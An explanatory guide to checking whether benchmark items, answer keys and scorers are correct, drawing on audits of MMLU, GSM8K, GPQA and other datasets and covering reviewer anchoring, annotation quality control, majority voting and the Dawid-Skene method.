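# How to check whether the items in a benchmark dataset are correct

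## What makes a benchmark item correct

A benchmark is a set of inputs, each paired with the output that counts as right, and researchers use it to score AI models on a task. The model answers every input, a program compares its answers with the recorded ones, and the score is usually the share that match. This method assumes that the recorded answers are right, but in many widely used benchmarks some of them are wrong.

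MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects. One of its Virology questions asks for the best current way to prevent future outbreaks of Ebola. The options are to rebuild the medical infrastructure and train staff, diagnose early with molecular kits, develop effective vaccines, or send EU and US army teams into West Africa. MMLU's recorded answer is to send the army teams. Gema, Ong and colleagues (*Are We Done with MMLU?*, 2025) found the question in a quiz for the textbook *Human Virology*, and the quiz gives a different answer.

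So a model that picks the vaccines can never score on this question, and a model that picks the army does. On a single question that hardly matters. But Gema and colleagues checked 100 Virology questions (part of a larger re-checked set, MMLU-Redux) and found a wrong recorded answer in 33 of them, so a model that knew virology perfectly would lose about a third of its marks. Ten leading models of the time all scored between 0.55 and 0.60 on the full section, which looks like a subject that no model had mastered. On the faultless questions alone, Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, rose from 0.57 to 0.93, and from eighth of the ten to a four-way tie for first. (The paper has it rising from 16th, but that rank comes from a longer leaderboard.)

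### The parts of an item

When a benchmark marks an answer, any of four parts can be wrong. The task description states what to do with every input. The input is the specific case, such as the Ebola question with its four options. The key, also called the label, gold answer or reference answer, is the output that the benchmark records as right. The scoring rule, or scorer, compares a model's output with the key and gives a mark.

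Strictly, an item is the input and its answer key, while the task description and the scorer serve the whole benchmark. A fault in either shared part still causes wrong marks on particular items, so a reviewer has to check all four. Some benchmarks have more parts. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a re-examination of the expert-level question set Humanity's Last Exam, treats the worked solution as a separate part and lists ten kinds of fault for it, five for the problem and four for the answer. Checking the solution separately makes sense because an answer can be right even when its derivation omits a necessary assumption.

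A toy benchmark makes the possible faults easier to see. Suppose a shop wants to find the customer messages that ask for money back. The task description is "Answer yes if the customer asks for a refund, otherwise no."

| Input | Key | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "I want my money back" | yes | sound |
| "Can I exchange this for a larger size?" | yes | wrong key |
| "This is the third time it has broken" | no | ambiguous |
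| Internal memo: "Till 2 is out of order until Friday" | no | not an instance of the task |
| "Do you open on Sundays?" | no | sound, but the scorer rejects "No." |

### What a sound item needs

The input has to be an instance of the described task. The memo isn't one, because no customer wrote it. A reviewer who checks only whether the key follows from the rule will miss this, since "otherwise no" seems to cover anything that is not a refund request. Any model that tends to answer "no" then gets credit that has nothing to do with reading customers' messages.

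The input must also contain the information a model needs to answer. One MMLU econometrics question refers to "equation 16" but doesn't include it. Text-to-SQL benchmarks, in which a model turns a question into a database query, can have the same problem. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) describes a question about how many products a company had discontinued, which had to be dropped because the database didn't contain that information.

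The answer key also has to be right. The customer who wants a larger size is asking for an exchange, and the description only mentions refunds, so "yes" is wrong. Real errors can be much subtler. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) lists questions that ask for values strictly between two limits, where the reference query uses SQL's BETWEEN, which includes the limits. The results differ only if a record falls exactly on a limit, so this kind of error can stay hidden until the data include such a record.

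An item is correct only if its key accepts every equally right answer. For example, a customer who writes "This is the third time it has broken" may want a refund or a repair, or may just be venting. If an item asks whether the customer is requesting a refund, "yes" and "no" are both defensible, so the key should not allow only "no". Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found a real example in GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school maths problems. James hires a horse-drawn carriage from 5 to 9 PM and gets one hour free. The first paid hour costs $15 and each hour after that is "twice the cost". If every later hour costs twice the first, he pays 15 + 30 + 30 = $75, which is the key. If the price doubles each hour, he pays 15 + 30 + 60 = $105, which is what most models answer. Land and Bikel think the doubling reading is the more natural English,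 but the other reading is also reasonable, so the item is ambiguous and its key is not plainly wrong.

Multiple-choice tests can have the same fault because of how their options are formatted. In a multiple-choice version of another maths benchmark, Land and Bikel found an item with two options that differ only by a space in the typesetting code. Both are correct, but only one is scored as correct. Changing the answer key to accept both would fix that item, but not the refund example about the broken product, where accepting both "yes" and "no" would mark every model correct.

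Last, the scorer has to accept a correct answer however the model phrases it. A scorer that looks for the exact string "no" will mark "No." wrong because of the capital letter and full stop. Stanford AI Lab describes a grader that accepts "4" and rejects "$4.00". About 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions were invalid as one public leaderboard graded them, and for about 28 of those the grading was the only problem. Exact matching is also the most common way to score. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found it in 81.3% of them. According to *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025), grading faults take more work to find than wrong answer keys, because a reviewer can't see them in the item and has to read models' answers.

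Scorers can also mark wrong answers as correct. If the reference query in a text-to-SQL item returns an empty table, any query that returns nothing will match it.

### Correct relative to what?

A key is correct or incorrect only under a particular task description. Changing the description to "Answer yes if the customer asks for a refund or an exchange, otherwise no" makes the key "yes" correct for the customer who wants a larger size, even though the message and the key stay the same. Adding the sentence "A complaint without a request counts as no" also makes the message about the product that keeps breaking a sound item.

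This causes trouble in practice because many task descriptions are incomplete or were never written down. Students collected the questions in MMLU from free online sources, with little documentation of how they did it. MMLU's Professional Law section assumes US law without stating it. Many of that section's answer keys are correct if the task is "answer according to US law", but models are given roughly "answer this question", and under that description some items have no single right answer. Two careful reviewers can disagree about such an item without either misreading it, because they made different assumptions about the task.

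There is a temptation here. Someone who wants to defend a key can nearly always invent a description that makes it right, so the description has to be settled before anyone looks at the keys. (Even so, it would take some ingenuity to rescue the army teams.)

### Where the faults come from

According to Land and Bikel, who checked suspicious items from several benchmarks by hand, the most common source of errors is a label set by rule. RM-Bench, for example, tests models that judge other models' replies. Each item is a prompt with two replies, and the key names the better one. To build the chat items, its makers had GPT-4o write a good reply and then planted factual errors in a copy, so the original is the better reply by construction. They then made a short and a long version of each, and for the hardest items they paired the short good reply with the long faulty one to test whether length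 and formatting would sway a judge.

The shortening sometimes ruined the good reply. One prompt asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The reply labeled better is a single sentence restating the request, with no code, and the reply labeled worse contains a working program. A model that prefers the program is marked wrong. The rule was a sensible proxy for quality, but nobody noticed the cases where it failed.

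Some errors are inherited from earlier benchmarks. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of benchmarks reuse material from existing ones, and the answer keys are usually reused without being checked. In one GSM8K problem, Marin and his neighbor Nancy each eat 4 apples a day, and the question is how many they eat together in 30 days. The correct answer is 8 × 30 = 240, but the key gives 150, apparently because the worked solution has Nancy eating one apple a day. When other researchers turned GSM8K into a multiple-choice test, they kept 150 as the right answer and did not include 240, so none of the options is correct.

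Land and Bikel traced another item through three datasets. It began as a calculus problem about a hawk that drops its prey, which asks for the length of the prey's path before it lands. The answer is 209.1 metres. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, converted the problem into a question with ten options, using a language model to write the wrong ones, and during the conversion the answer key became 198.7. JudgeBench, a test for models that grade answers, then reused the question and its key. Its version has two worked replies, one ending in 198.7 and the other in 202.7. Both are wrong, but a judge is scored as correct for preferring the first.

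Parsing mistakes can make an answer key that was right for the original exam wrong for the question in the dataset. A program or a person may miscopy an answer from the source, so that B becomes C. In MMLU's College Chemistry section, questions that ran over several lines in the original were parsed incorrectly, so that part of the question became option A and the real option D disappeared. In ThaiExam, a benchmark made from Thai school and professional exams, the software that read text from images sometimes mistook the Thai numeral ๗ (seven) for the similar-looking ๓ (three).

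Some answer keys were correct when written but are now outdated. SelfAware, a question set from 2023, lists China as the most populous country in the world, and the answer is now India. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) identified the questions whose answers change over time in five popular factual benchmarks and compared their keys with current answers that were looked up automatically. By July 2025, at least 24% of these time-sensitive questions had an outdated key in each benchmark, and the figure was 64% in BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions from 2019. These shares are probably somewhat high. When people checked a sample of the automatic look-ups, about one in ten did not reflect the evidence found, and a bad look-up will usually disagree with the key and make it seem outdated. Still, on 17 to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the benchmark, GPT-4o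 mini matched the current answer and was marked wrong. Including a date in the question would have prevented most of these errors.

A missing date is one example of a broader fault, in which an item's author leaves out context they had in mind. Experts later corrected part of BIXBench, a set of data-analysis tasks in biology. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) splits their corrections into 24 faults, 21 of them in the instructions. One question asks for a correlation without specifying whether to use expression levels, fold changes or P-values. Gema and colleagues consider unstated context especially hard to catch. The question reads well, and a reviewer who shares the author's assumptions fills the gap without noticing it.

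### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which judges who look at the same items reach the same verdict, and validity is whether that verdict is right. Two American lawyers reviewing MMLU's law questions might agree on every answer key while both overlook that some questions don't say which country's law applies. Their judgments would be reliable but, on those questions, wrong. Bean and colleagues use "construct validity" for a separate issue, whether a task measures the ability in its name. A benchmark can lack construct validity even if every item is sound.

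## How one reviewer judges one item

Most of these faults look obvious once someone has pointed them out. Finding them unprompted is harder, and it depends a good deal on the order in which the reviewer does things. This order works:

1. Read the task description.
2. Cover the key and read the input. Decide whether it is an instance of the task and whether it contains everything an answer needs.
3. Answer it, and write the answer down.
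4. Try to defend a different answer.
5. Uncover the key and compare.
6. If the key and the written answer differ, look for the original source.
7. Record the type of fault, how serious it is, and the evidence.

Moore and Diana (2026), in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items*, would have the reviewer note an item's format and intended test-takers before judging anything. They point out that two defensible options spoil a question with a single best answer, but not one that asks for every option that applies. They would also allow "uncertain" as a verdict.

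Step 4 is easy to skip when the reviewer's own answer matches the key, but the item can still be wrong. In one of MMLU's Formal Logic questions, (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C is marked right and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C is marked wrong, although the two formulas are equivalent. A reviewer would miss this error without checking whether each of the other options could also be right.

A mismatch at step 5 may be the reviewer's mistake, and checking the item's source often settles the question. In College Chemistry, for example, some MMLU keys differ from the answers in their source material, for no known reason. But sources contain mistakes too (most of the bad Formal Logic questions come from an educational website), so a key that matches its source can still be wrong.

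The reviewers for *HLE-Verified* sensibly don't reject an item merely because its worked solution has a flaw, since models are usually graded on the final answer. They send the item for a second audit if the flaw points to a hidden assumption or conflicts with the answer.

### Why the key stays covered

People who see an answer before forming their own tend to move toward it, which psychologists call anchoring. The clearest evidence of anchoring in annotation comes from *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016), in which five trained MIT students marked which word depends on which in 360 sentences from learners' essays. For each sentence, one student started from scratch and another corrected the result. A third student corrected the output of a parsing program called Turbo, and a fourth corrected the output of another parser, RBG. This gave each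 sentence three corrected versions. If the starting point didn't matter, each program should have scored about the same against all three.

Each program scored higher against its own corrected output. Both got about 82% of words right when judged against the version that a human had started. Turbo scored 89% and RBG 85% against the corrected Turbo output, while RBG scored 88% and Turbo 84% against the corrected RBG output. The fifth student then compared the versions without knowing their origin and preferred the human-started one in 57 to 64% of the places where they differed. The student preferred it in 74 to 85% of the places where a reviewer had approved a choice that only one of the programs made. So the reviewers, who had months of practice at this job, had approved a fair number of real mistakes.

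*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to benchmark review, because its participants answered nearly the same question a reviewer does. Each of 2,784 online workers saw tables from company reports with a proposed greenhouse gas figure, "according to the AI", and had to say whether it was correct. Some of the figures contained planted errors. Workers caught 82% of the garbled numbers, about 77% of the numbers taken from the wrong year or category, and 31% of the errors that could be spotted only by applying the written rules for what counts as an emission. Every group saw suggestions, so we can't tell how many of these misses the suggestion caused and how many came from the difficulty of the rules. Still, benchmark reviewers most need to catch errors like these, which show up only when an item is checked against the task description.

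Beck and colleagues also found that workers rejected fewer figures when they had to type in the right value for each one they rejected. A review form that requires an explanation only from reviewers who disagree with the key will probably have the same effect. If reviewers instead write down their own answer to every item before seeing the key, agreeing and disagreeing take similar effort.

*Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019), however, found that suggested labels raised agreement, saved time and introduced negligible bias. I would not put too much weight on the higher agreement, since two people swayed by the same suggestion will also agree more.

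In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), though, the groups given suggestions were also more accurate, and they corrected many of the suggestions. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), people labelling video accepted only 24% of the pre-filled segments unchanged, but the paper cautions that someone can edit a suggestion heavily and still be building on it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found anchoring among crowd workers on a subjective task and left open whether domain experts would resist it better.

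None of these experiments used benchmark keys. Good suggestions probably help reviewers, but bad ones probably hurt, and bad keys are what the reviewer is trying to find. Covering the key also takes almost no extra effort, since a reviewer who can't answer the item without it can't judge the item anyway.

Hiding the key from a reviewer is only a partial precaution if they can see another answer, because that answer may sway them too. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked doctors to answer 319 hard medical exam questions from MedQA. The doctors couldn't see the key, but they could see a long answer from GPT-4, which was wrong 80% of the time when checked against the key. From question 150 onward, the researchers warned them that the model did badly on these questions. After the warning, one doctor, who answered all 319, agreed with the model less (58% of the time,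 down from 69%) and with the key more (58%, up from 46%). The pool of doctors who gave second opinions showed no change. This is weak evidence, since the shift appeared in one doctor and there was no random assignment, but it's consistent with the model's answers having swayed that doctor.

### The MMLU-Redux protocol

Gema and colleagues built a shorter version of this order into a decision tree. The reviewer takes four questions in turn and stops at the first fault:

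| Question | Fault, if there is one |
|---|---|
| Is the question well presented? | unclear question |
| Are the options well presented? | unclear options |
| How many options are correct? | no correct answer, or several correct answers |
| Is the one correct option the key? | wrong key |

Fourteen experts, all of them authors of the paper, applied the tree to 5,700 questions, 100 drawn at random from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The instructions encouraged them to search the web for the exact question and its options. If they found the source, they considered its answer but made the final decision using their own expertise. If they didn't, they looked for support in sources such as textbooks and government websites. A reviewer who was still unsure marked the question "expert". Reviewers could also record a question's likely source, a better answer and a guess at what had caused the error.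 The tree checks the answer key last, but the instructions don't tell reviewers to cover it until then.

Two refund messages from the toy benchmark show how the tree works. "Can I exchange this for a larger size?" is clear, and so are the options "yes" and "no". Only "no" is correct, but the key is "yes", so the verdict is a wrong key. For "This is the third time it has broken", two reviewers may agree that the item is faulty but disagree about why. One may stop at the first question and record an unclear question, because it's unclear what the customer wants. The other may find the message clear, go on to the third question and record several correct answers.

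(The internal memo about the till gets through the tree without a scratch, because the tree never asks whether the input is an instance of the task. That check needs its own step.)

Weighting each subject by its size, Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions are faulty. Wrong answer keys account for only 1.42 percentage points of that, and unclear questions for 2.47. Virology has the highest rate, with 57 faulty questions out of 100. Professional Law had 18 faulty questions in its sample of 100, but it is by far the largest subject, so by this estimate it contains almost a third of all the faulty questions in MMLU.

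For five subjects, three annotators judged the same questions, and the paper reports their agreement as Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance):

| Subject | Faulty, of 100 | Most common fault | Kappa, faulty or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 57 | wrong key (33) | 0.67 |
| Logical Fallacies | 26 | unclear question (14) | 0.71 |
| College Chemistry | 25 | wrong key (21) | 0.95 |
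| Human Sexuality | 17 | unclear question (11) | 0.64 |
| Formal Logic | 13 | several correct answers (9) | 1.0 |

Agreement is nearly perfect in the two subjects where a reviewer can often work out the answer on paper, and much lower where the verdict depends on sources or on how clear a question seems.

Removing the faulty questions changed the ten leading models' rankings within subjects. In College Chemistry, GPT-4 Turbo went from last (0.53) to joint first (0.76), while Qwen2 72B went from first (0.65) to eighth (0.68). Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from first to joint fifth in Logical Fallacies but stayed first in Professional Law, where Qwen2 rose from ninth to second. Some of these changes in rank reflect very small differences in score. With only 43 Virology questions left, one question separates joint first from joint fifth in that subject.

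The Human Sexuality results can't be right. Removing 17 faulty questions out of 100 supposedly lowers GPT-4's score from 0.91 to 0.43 and raises Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 0.37 to 0.94. But GPT-4 made only nine mistakes on the full set, so it must have answered at least 74 of the remaining 83 questions correctly, a score of 0.89. Something other than the faulty questions changed the scores.

Gema and colleagues also noticed that in Professional Law and Formal Logic the models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. They suggest that the models may have memorised MMLU's answer key. That is possible, but most of the faulty questions in those two subjects (11 of 18 and 9 of 13) have several correct answers. The key can be one of those answers, so a model can match it without having memorised it.

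### Relabel or delete

MMLU-Redux leaves every question and key unchanged and adds the verdict, so that users can filter as they like. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) instead wanted "platinum" benchmarks, on which a perfect score is possible, so that every remaining error is the model's own. They correct the key if the question is sound and delete the question if it isn't. Under that rule, the exchange message stays with its key changed to "no", and the message about the product that keeps breaking is deleted.

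They applied it to 3,662 questions sampled from fifteen older benchmarks, deleted 662, and relabelled 26 of the 3,000 they kept. Of the deleted questions, 352 came from the 600 sampled from VQA v2.0, a set of questions about pictures. The team rewrote all the VQA v2.0 answer keys in a new format, so there is no count of how many were wrong. In the other fourteen benchmarks, they deleted 310 questions and relabelled 26.

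One of the corrected items says a person has 14 bags of cookies, asks how many bags the person has, and lists 2 as the answer. The deleted items include a farm problem with ten stalls in one sentence and twenty in the next, and a geometry problem whose equations are missing. Deleting the geometry problem is practical because repairing it would mean inventing a new one. The three reading comprehension sets lost 193 of 750 questions, mostly because nobody could list every acceptable answer. Some SQuAD 2.0 questions never made sense. The dataset was meant to include questions that the passage can't answer, and one worker wrote "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" by changing "is" to "isn't".

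The counts are a minimum because the team inspected only questions that at least one model got wrong. Truong and colleagues later found more invalid questions in two of the benchmarks.

Whichever rule a reviewer follows, the old version should stay available. In *Test Set Quality in Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Kranti, Bernier-Colborne and colleagues (2025) checked French and Telugu test sets by hand and found that the corrections changed some models' scores by almost 10%. They argue that test sets need version numbers, like software.

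### Questions that experts write and check

Reviewers can also answer items blind before a benchmark is released. The best-known example is GPQA (2023), a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. An expert wrote each question, and a second expert in the same field tried to answer it and gave comments. The writer then revised the question, and another expert tried the new version. Three non-experts also tried it, to show that the answer was hard to look up. The process cost about $120,000.

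The experts matched the writer's answer 65% of the time. In a quarter of the mismatches, the expert described a mistake of their own. Counting these as matches raises the figure to about 74%, which leaves up to 26% of the full GPQA collection in doubt. GPQA Diamond, the subset now in wide use, has 198 questions. For each, either both experts matched the writer, or one did and the other made a demonstrable mistake.

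Experts have already seen the answer key when they concede a mistake. One question on quantum computing refers to the Kraus operators of a state, but only operations on states have Kraus operators. The first expert got the question wrong and blamed carelessness. The second objected to the wording, but it stayed because the process allowed only one revision, after the first expert's review. One of the coefficients is also wrong. The keyed answer still holds, because a good physicist can reach it by elimination.

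Later checks suggest that few GPQA Diamond answer keys are wrong. Recchia and colleagues had twenty validators, 17 of them with relevant PhDs, review all 198 questions, and set aside seven over disagreements with the question writers. In several of those cases, one of GPQA's own experts had already expressed doubt. The validators could see the solutions, so seven may be an undercount. Land and Bikel didn't judge whether the GPQA keys were correct, but their statistical screen flagged six questions on which stronger models converge on an answer other than the key. They suspect that in most of these the models are choosing a convincing wrong option.

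Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, lists a top score of 96.3% on GPQA Diamond. A model that answered every question correctly would score 96.5%, losing marks only on the seven questions with wrong answer keys. The best models may be missing other questions, but they have little room left to raise their scores except by matching the wrong keys.

Human reviewers missed most of the errors in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Expert mathematicians wrote the problems, and others reviewed them for correctness and ambiguity. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, had a random subsample reviewed a second time and found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that, a month later, 135 problems had been corrected and 12 removed. Together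 these were 42% of the set, about eight times the error rate found in the second human review. The human reviewers probably missed so many errors because a typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and a reviewer who reads the solution instead of solving the problem can see the answer key.

### Items that one reviewer cannot settle

A reviewer can check an item properly and still be unable to tell whether its key is correct. One MMLU question in Global Facts is about how corrupt Ethiopians thought their political parties were in 2013. Our World in Data supports the key, while Transparency International's Global Corruption Barometer supports a different answer. Both sources are respectable, and the question doesn't name either.

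An unstated jurisdiction is a worse problem, because a reviewer from the right country may never notice it. MMLU's accounting and law questions both have this problem. Recchia and colleagues had doctors, most of them trained in British practice, answer questions from MedQA, which is American. The doctors spent a median of 29 minutes on each question and could look things up. On 97 of the 319 questions, neither of the two doctors chose the key. The question may have been too hard, the key may have been wrong, or British and American doctors may treat the condition differently, and a reviewer can't tell which from the answers alone.

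In cases like these, it is useful to record both answers, the assumption or source behind each, and that the question is unresolved. A reviewer who just picks the more likely answer and marks the answer key right or wrong loses that information.

Some items can't be settled by any source. Recchia and colleagues also used 48 questions about Lojban, an invented language, each asking which of two sentences is grammatical. One expert accepted all the answer keys, but the other objected to 18 because both sentences in those questions broke certain rules of construction. Lojban speakers disagree about whether breaking those rules makes a sentence ungrammatical. The researchers kept the 18 questions but put them in a separate class, so that anyone using the set can decide whether to count them.

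## How a team of annotators is controlled

One careful reviewer can check a few hundred items. A benchmark with several thousand needs a team, and most of the team won't have written the task description. The project lead has to find out whether the annotators all understand the description the same way and whether they understand it correctly. Suppose the shop from the toy benchmark now hires twenty people to label 5,000 customer messages.

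### From guidelines to spot check

The shop starts with written guidelines, which add rulings on borderline cases to the one-sentence task description, for example that an exchange is not a refund and that a complaint without a request counts as "no". Guidelines only cover the cases their author thought of, but a small team of experts can settle a lot in advance this way. *A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues, 2026) describes how three professors and a researcher built 3,465 questions on classical Islamic scholarship. They first agreed on requirements for a usable question, for example that it stays true to its source and that someone can grade the answer. Because Islamic jurists disagree about many rulings, the team tied its legal questions to a fixed list of source works.

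A pilot round finds some of the remaining gaps in the guidelines. A few people label a small batch, including as many awkward messages as the shop can find, and compare results. If half of them answer "yes" to "Can I have store credit instead?", the guidelines need another line. Someone has to read the disputed messages, because low agreement can also come from too little training or a subjective task, as *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) points out. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) recommends that the project's managers or experts do the first pilot and the real annotators the next one, because experts fill gaps in the guidelines from their own knowledge without noticing. The pilot misses anything too rare to turn up in a small batch, and any misreading that everyone in the pilot shares.

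Each new ruling can make earlier labels wrong, so Klie and colleagues recommend working in batches and changing the rules only between them. The team then knows which version of the rules each label was made under and can redo the labels affected by a change.

Before starting, each annotator takes a qualification test, a short set of messages with known answers, which screens out people who haven't read the guidelines or can't apply them. Many projects instead use a cheaper filter and admit anyone with enough completed tasks and a high approval rate on the crowdsourcing platform. One analysis that Klie and colleagues cite found no clear relation between such filters and quality, and criticized them for pushing workers into badly paid tasks just to qualify. Qualification tests also have a weakness, because people may work more carefully on the test than on the job.

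To notice when an annotator gets tired or starts clicking at random, the shop mixes hidden control questions into the ordinary work. These are messages with known answers that annotators can't tell apart from the rest. A handful per person isn't enough, because an annotator who is right 80% of the time will get ten out of ten about once in nine tries. Easy controls catch only inattention. To catch a misreading of the rules, the controls have to include exchanges and complaints, and whoever wrote their answers must have read the rules correctly.

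Another easy check is to include the same message twice and compare its labels. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) applied this check to PolicyGuardBench, a released dataset whose labels say whether a computer agent's recorded actions broke a policy. It found 279 groups of identical inputs with conflicting labels, 780 records in all. No model can match every label in such a group. A reviewer can't tell from the conflict alone which label is right, or whether the input has lost a detail that once separated the cases.

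Adjudication settles disagreements when several people label the same item. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physics PhD students went through 250 questions on which an automatic grader had rejected a model's answer, and decided whether the model, the grader or the benchmark was at fault. Two students judged 196 of the questions and disagreed on 56, all of which were settled by a third review. The 140 questions on which both agreed got no third review, which is normal but is the main weakness of adjudication. The students had also read the reference solution and a preliminary review written by an AI, which may have anchored some of them.

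The last step is a spot check, in which someone judges a random sample of the finished items, including those that nobody disputed. The result depends heavily on who judges them. For TACRED, a dataset about how the people and organisations named in a sentence are related, the original team inspected 300 items and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. Another team later went through the whole dataset and put the figure at 23.9%. The small sample can't be the main reason for the gap, although Klie and colleagues treat the case as a lesson about sample size. At 23.9%, a random sample of 300 would contain about 72 wrong items and almost never fewer than 50, but the original team found about 20. Unless their sample was far from random, they must have passed many labels that the later team rejected, and they would have done the same with a sample of 3,000.

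### What repeated judgments are worth

Suppose each annotator is right with probability 0.8 and their errors are independent, meaning that one person's mistake on a message makes nobody else's more likely. A majority of three is right if all three are right, or exactly two:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

For a majority of five, the cases are five, four or three right:

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.3277 + 0.4096 + 0.2048 = 0.9421

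On the shop's 5,000 messages, that means about 1,000 errors with one annotator per message, 520 with three and 290 with five. Going from one annotator to three takes 10,000 extra labels and removes 480 errors, while the next 10,000 labels remove 230. Majority voting can also increase errors. If each annotator labels a certain kind of message correctly only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time.

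The independence assumption usually fails because annotators read the same guidelines. Suppose the shop left the line about exchanges out of the guidelines, and every annotator labels the 500 exchange requests among the 5,000 messages as refund requests. On the other 4,500 messages each annotator is right eight times in nine, so each is still right 80% of the time overall. But now a majority of three is right on 86.9% of the messages and a majority of five on 89.0%, and adding more annotators cannot raise accuracy above 90%. Because the annotators agree on the 500 wrong keys, these look like the most reliable labels in the dataset, and the adjudicator never sees them. A control question about an exchange would have caught the problem on the first day.

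### Weighting annotators: the Dawid and Skene method

A majority vote counts every annotator equally, although some are more careful than others and some lean towards one answer. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the true labels and each annotator's habits at the same time, without any known answers. Here is a small example with 100 messages and three annotators.

| Messages | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Majority |
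|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 20 | no | yes | no | no |
| 20 | no | no | yes | no |
| 16 | no | no | no | no |

Ben answers "yes" to any message that mentions money, and Cleo answers "yes" to any complaint. Four messages are complaints that mention money but don't ask for anything, such as "I paid good money for this and it broke in a week". Under the guidelines, the correct answer for these is "no", but the majority answer is "yes".

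1. Estimate the true labels. The majority vote will do as a first guess, which gives 44 messages with "yes" and 56 with "no".
2. Estimate each annotator's confusion table, which records how often they give each answer when the true label is "yes" and when it is "no". Ana said "no" to 4 of the 44 supposed refund requests and to all 56 of the others. Ben said "yes" to all 44, but also to 20 of the 56. Cleo's table is the same as Ben's.
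3. Use the tables to estimate the labels again. For the four disputed messages, multiply the share of messages with a given label by the chance that each annotator would answer as they did. If the label is "yes", this gives 0.44 × 4/44 × 1 × 1 = 0.040. If it is "no", it gives 0.56 × 1 × 20/56 × 20/56 = 0.071. So "no" is now the likelier label, with a probability of 0.071 / (0.040 + 0.071), or 64%.
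4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. Each disputed message now counts as 36% of a "yes" and 64% of a "no" in the tables, which makes Ana look more reliable and the other two less so. The probability of "no" rises to 86%, then 94%, then 98%. Stop when the numbers settle.

Ana outvotes Ben and Cleo because a "yes" from either of them is weak evidence. They answer "yes" for more than a third of the messages whose correct answer is "no".

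The method also assumes that annotators err independently once the true label is fixed, so a shared misunderstanding breaks it too. Suppose Ben and Cleo both think exchanges are refunds and are otherwise perfect. All three say "yes" to 40 messages and "no" to another 40, and on 20 exchange requests Ana alone says "no". The majority makes 60 messages "yes", and Ben and Cleo match it every time. In step 3 the probability of "no" for the exchange requests comes out as exactly zero, and Ana's table records that she misses a third of all refund requests. (She is the only one who read the guidelines.)

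Studies that Klie and colleagues cite found that such methods can produce better labels than voting, though usually only slightly better. The difference matters most when some annotators are careless or spam the task.

### What dataset papers report

Klie and colleagues also counted how often projects use these controls. They collected 591 papers that introduced text datasets, nearly all from the main conferences in the field. In 314 of them, people had annotated, written or checked the data. The shares below are based on the roughly 300 papers with human annotators.

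| Control | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators | 156 | 52% |
| Separate validation step | 125 | 41% |
| Minimum record on the platform | 80 | 26% |
| Work in batches, with revisions | 68 | 22% |
| Pilot study | 67 | 22% |
| Qualification test | 56 | 18% |
| Annotator training | 55 | 18% |
| Estimated error rate | 54 | 18% |
| Control questions | 28 | 9% |

Of the papers in which annotators' labels had to be combined, 34% used a majority vote, 14% had someone go through the labels by hand, and 46% didn't clearly describe their method. Two papers used Dawid and Skene's method. Another tried a method of this kind and found that plain voting worked better.

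Papers often applied even the popular controls poorly. Just over half of those that measured agreement did not interpret the number, and none gave a margin of error. Of 80 estimated error rates, 64 came from a sample, typically of 200 items, and no paper justified its sample size. Klie and colleagues recommend at least 500 items. They rated quality management as excellent in about a quarter of the papers and as subpar in about 30%. A subpar rating meant that the paper reported no agreement, validation, inspection or similar control.

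The teams behind some of the subpar projects may have done more than they wrote down. But the sample leans towards popular datasets, so Klie and colleagues think the field as a whole does worse than the sample. They acknowledge that having one of them do all the annotation, over more than 100 hours and several passes, is a weak design by their own standards.

The counts also can't show which controls work. Klie and colleagues note that few studies have measured how any of them affects quality. The best evidence they cite is a meta-analysis of training, which found that more intensive training is associated with higher agreement and that experts benefit too. But higher agreement doesn't establish that the labels are correct, because a trainer who misunderstands the task can also raise it.

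### Pay and time pressure

Even less is known about pay. Klie and colleagues suggest bonuses for good results on control questions or for staying with a task, but warn that annotators may learn to focus on the bonus target and neglect everything else. Only 13 papers in their survey mentioned a bonus, and the survey gives no figures on how bonuses affect correctness. Eleven papers discarded labels made improbably fast. This removes the work of annotators who click without reading, but not of those who read slowly and misunderstand the rule.

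In the nearest thing to an experiment, extra typing made Beck and colleagues' workers reject fewer figures. A worker paid per item has a reason to save effort all day.

### Humanity's Last Exam

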